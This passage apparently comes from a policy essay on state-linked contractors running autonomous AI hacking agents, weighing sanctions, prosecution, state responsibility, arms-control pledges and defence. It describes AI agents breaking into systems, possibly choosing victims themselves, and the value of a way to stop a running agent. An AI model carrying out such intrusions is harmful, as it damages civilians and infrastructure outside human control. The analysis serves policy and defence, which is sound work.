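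Sanctions have had mixed results. They seem to hurt companies that want Western customers, such as NSO, which lobbied for years to escape American restrictions. There is no similar evidence about i-Soon, whose known customers were almost all Chinese agencies. A contractor that runs AI agents needs powerful chips as well as skilled staff, which could make it easier to hurt with sanctions than an ordinary hacking firm. But it might rent the chips through an unsanctioned company.

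The detailed records that agents leave may make prosecution easier by providing better evidence than in most earlier cases. But prosecution may also become harder if contractors need fewer staff, since a company with five employees gives the police fewer people to arrest when they travel than one with a hundred. A defendant could also argue that the agent chose the victim. This defence should be weak if the defendant deliberately set the agent to break into other people's systems, but it could complicate a charge that requires intent to cause particular damage.

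The rules of state responsibility do not change when an autonomous agent carries out an operation, and the victim still has to connect the contractor to the government. A state's duty to stop harm from its own territory is more promising, because a victim could ask a government to shut down an agent running on servers in its country without accusing the government of having sent it. The government could agree and present its cooperation as help. This could end an incident quickly, provided the contractor had kept a way to stop its agent, although it may seem unfair to let a guilty state avoid admitting its role.

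*When AI Runs the Operations* considers a complete ban on autonomous offensive cyber agents unlikely because their advantages are too great, earlier attempts at cyber arms control achieved little, and states have failed to reach a binding agreement even on lethal autonomous weapons. It recommends that states promise to keep the agents away from nuclear command systems and affirm that existing norms against attacking civilians and critical infrastructure apply to their use.

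No inspector could verify a state's promise to keep autonomous agents away from nuclear systems and civilian infrastructure. States are more likely to keep the nuclear part of the promise, because a state that broke it might face a nuclear alert even if no one could prove who was responsible. The Pentagon already makes its testers look for possible interactions with nuclear command systems, though no treaty requires it. Other governments could do the same in secret without losing deniability. Promises about civilian infrastructure are weaker, because threatening to cut off power or water is part of what makes these weapons attractive.

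Defence is the one measure that works without knowing who the attacker is, and it is becoming more urgent. *When AI Runs the Operations* cites tests by Irregular in which leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking problems rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent by late that year. Large companies can respond with their own AI, as Hugging Face did when its monitoring found the intruders before OpenAI knew they were there, but small utilities, hospitals and volunteer software projects mostly cannot.

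More warnings will not necessarily help defenders. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many poor reports written by AI. Someone has to sort the reports, write the fixes and install them, and governments could pay for that work where the market does not. Much of the work of defence is ordinary. Two-factor authentication helped keep a former i-Soon employee out of an American trade agency, and a disconnected gate protected the dam in Rye.
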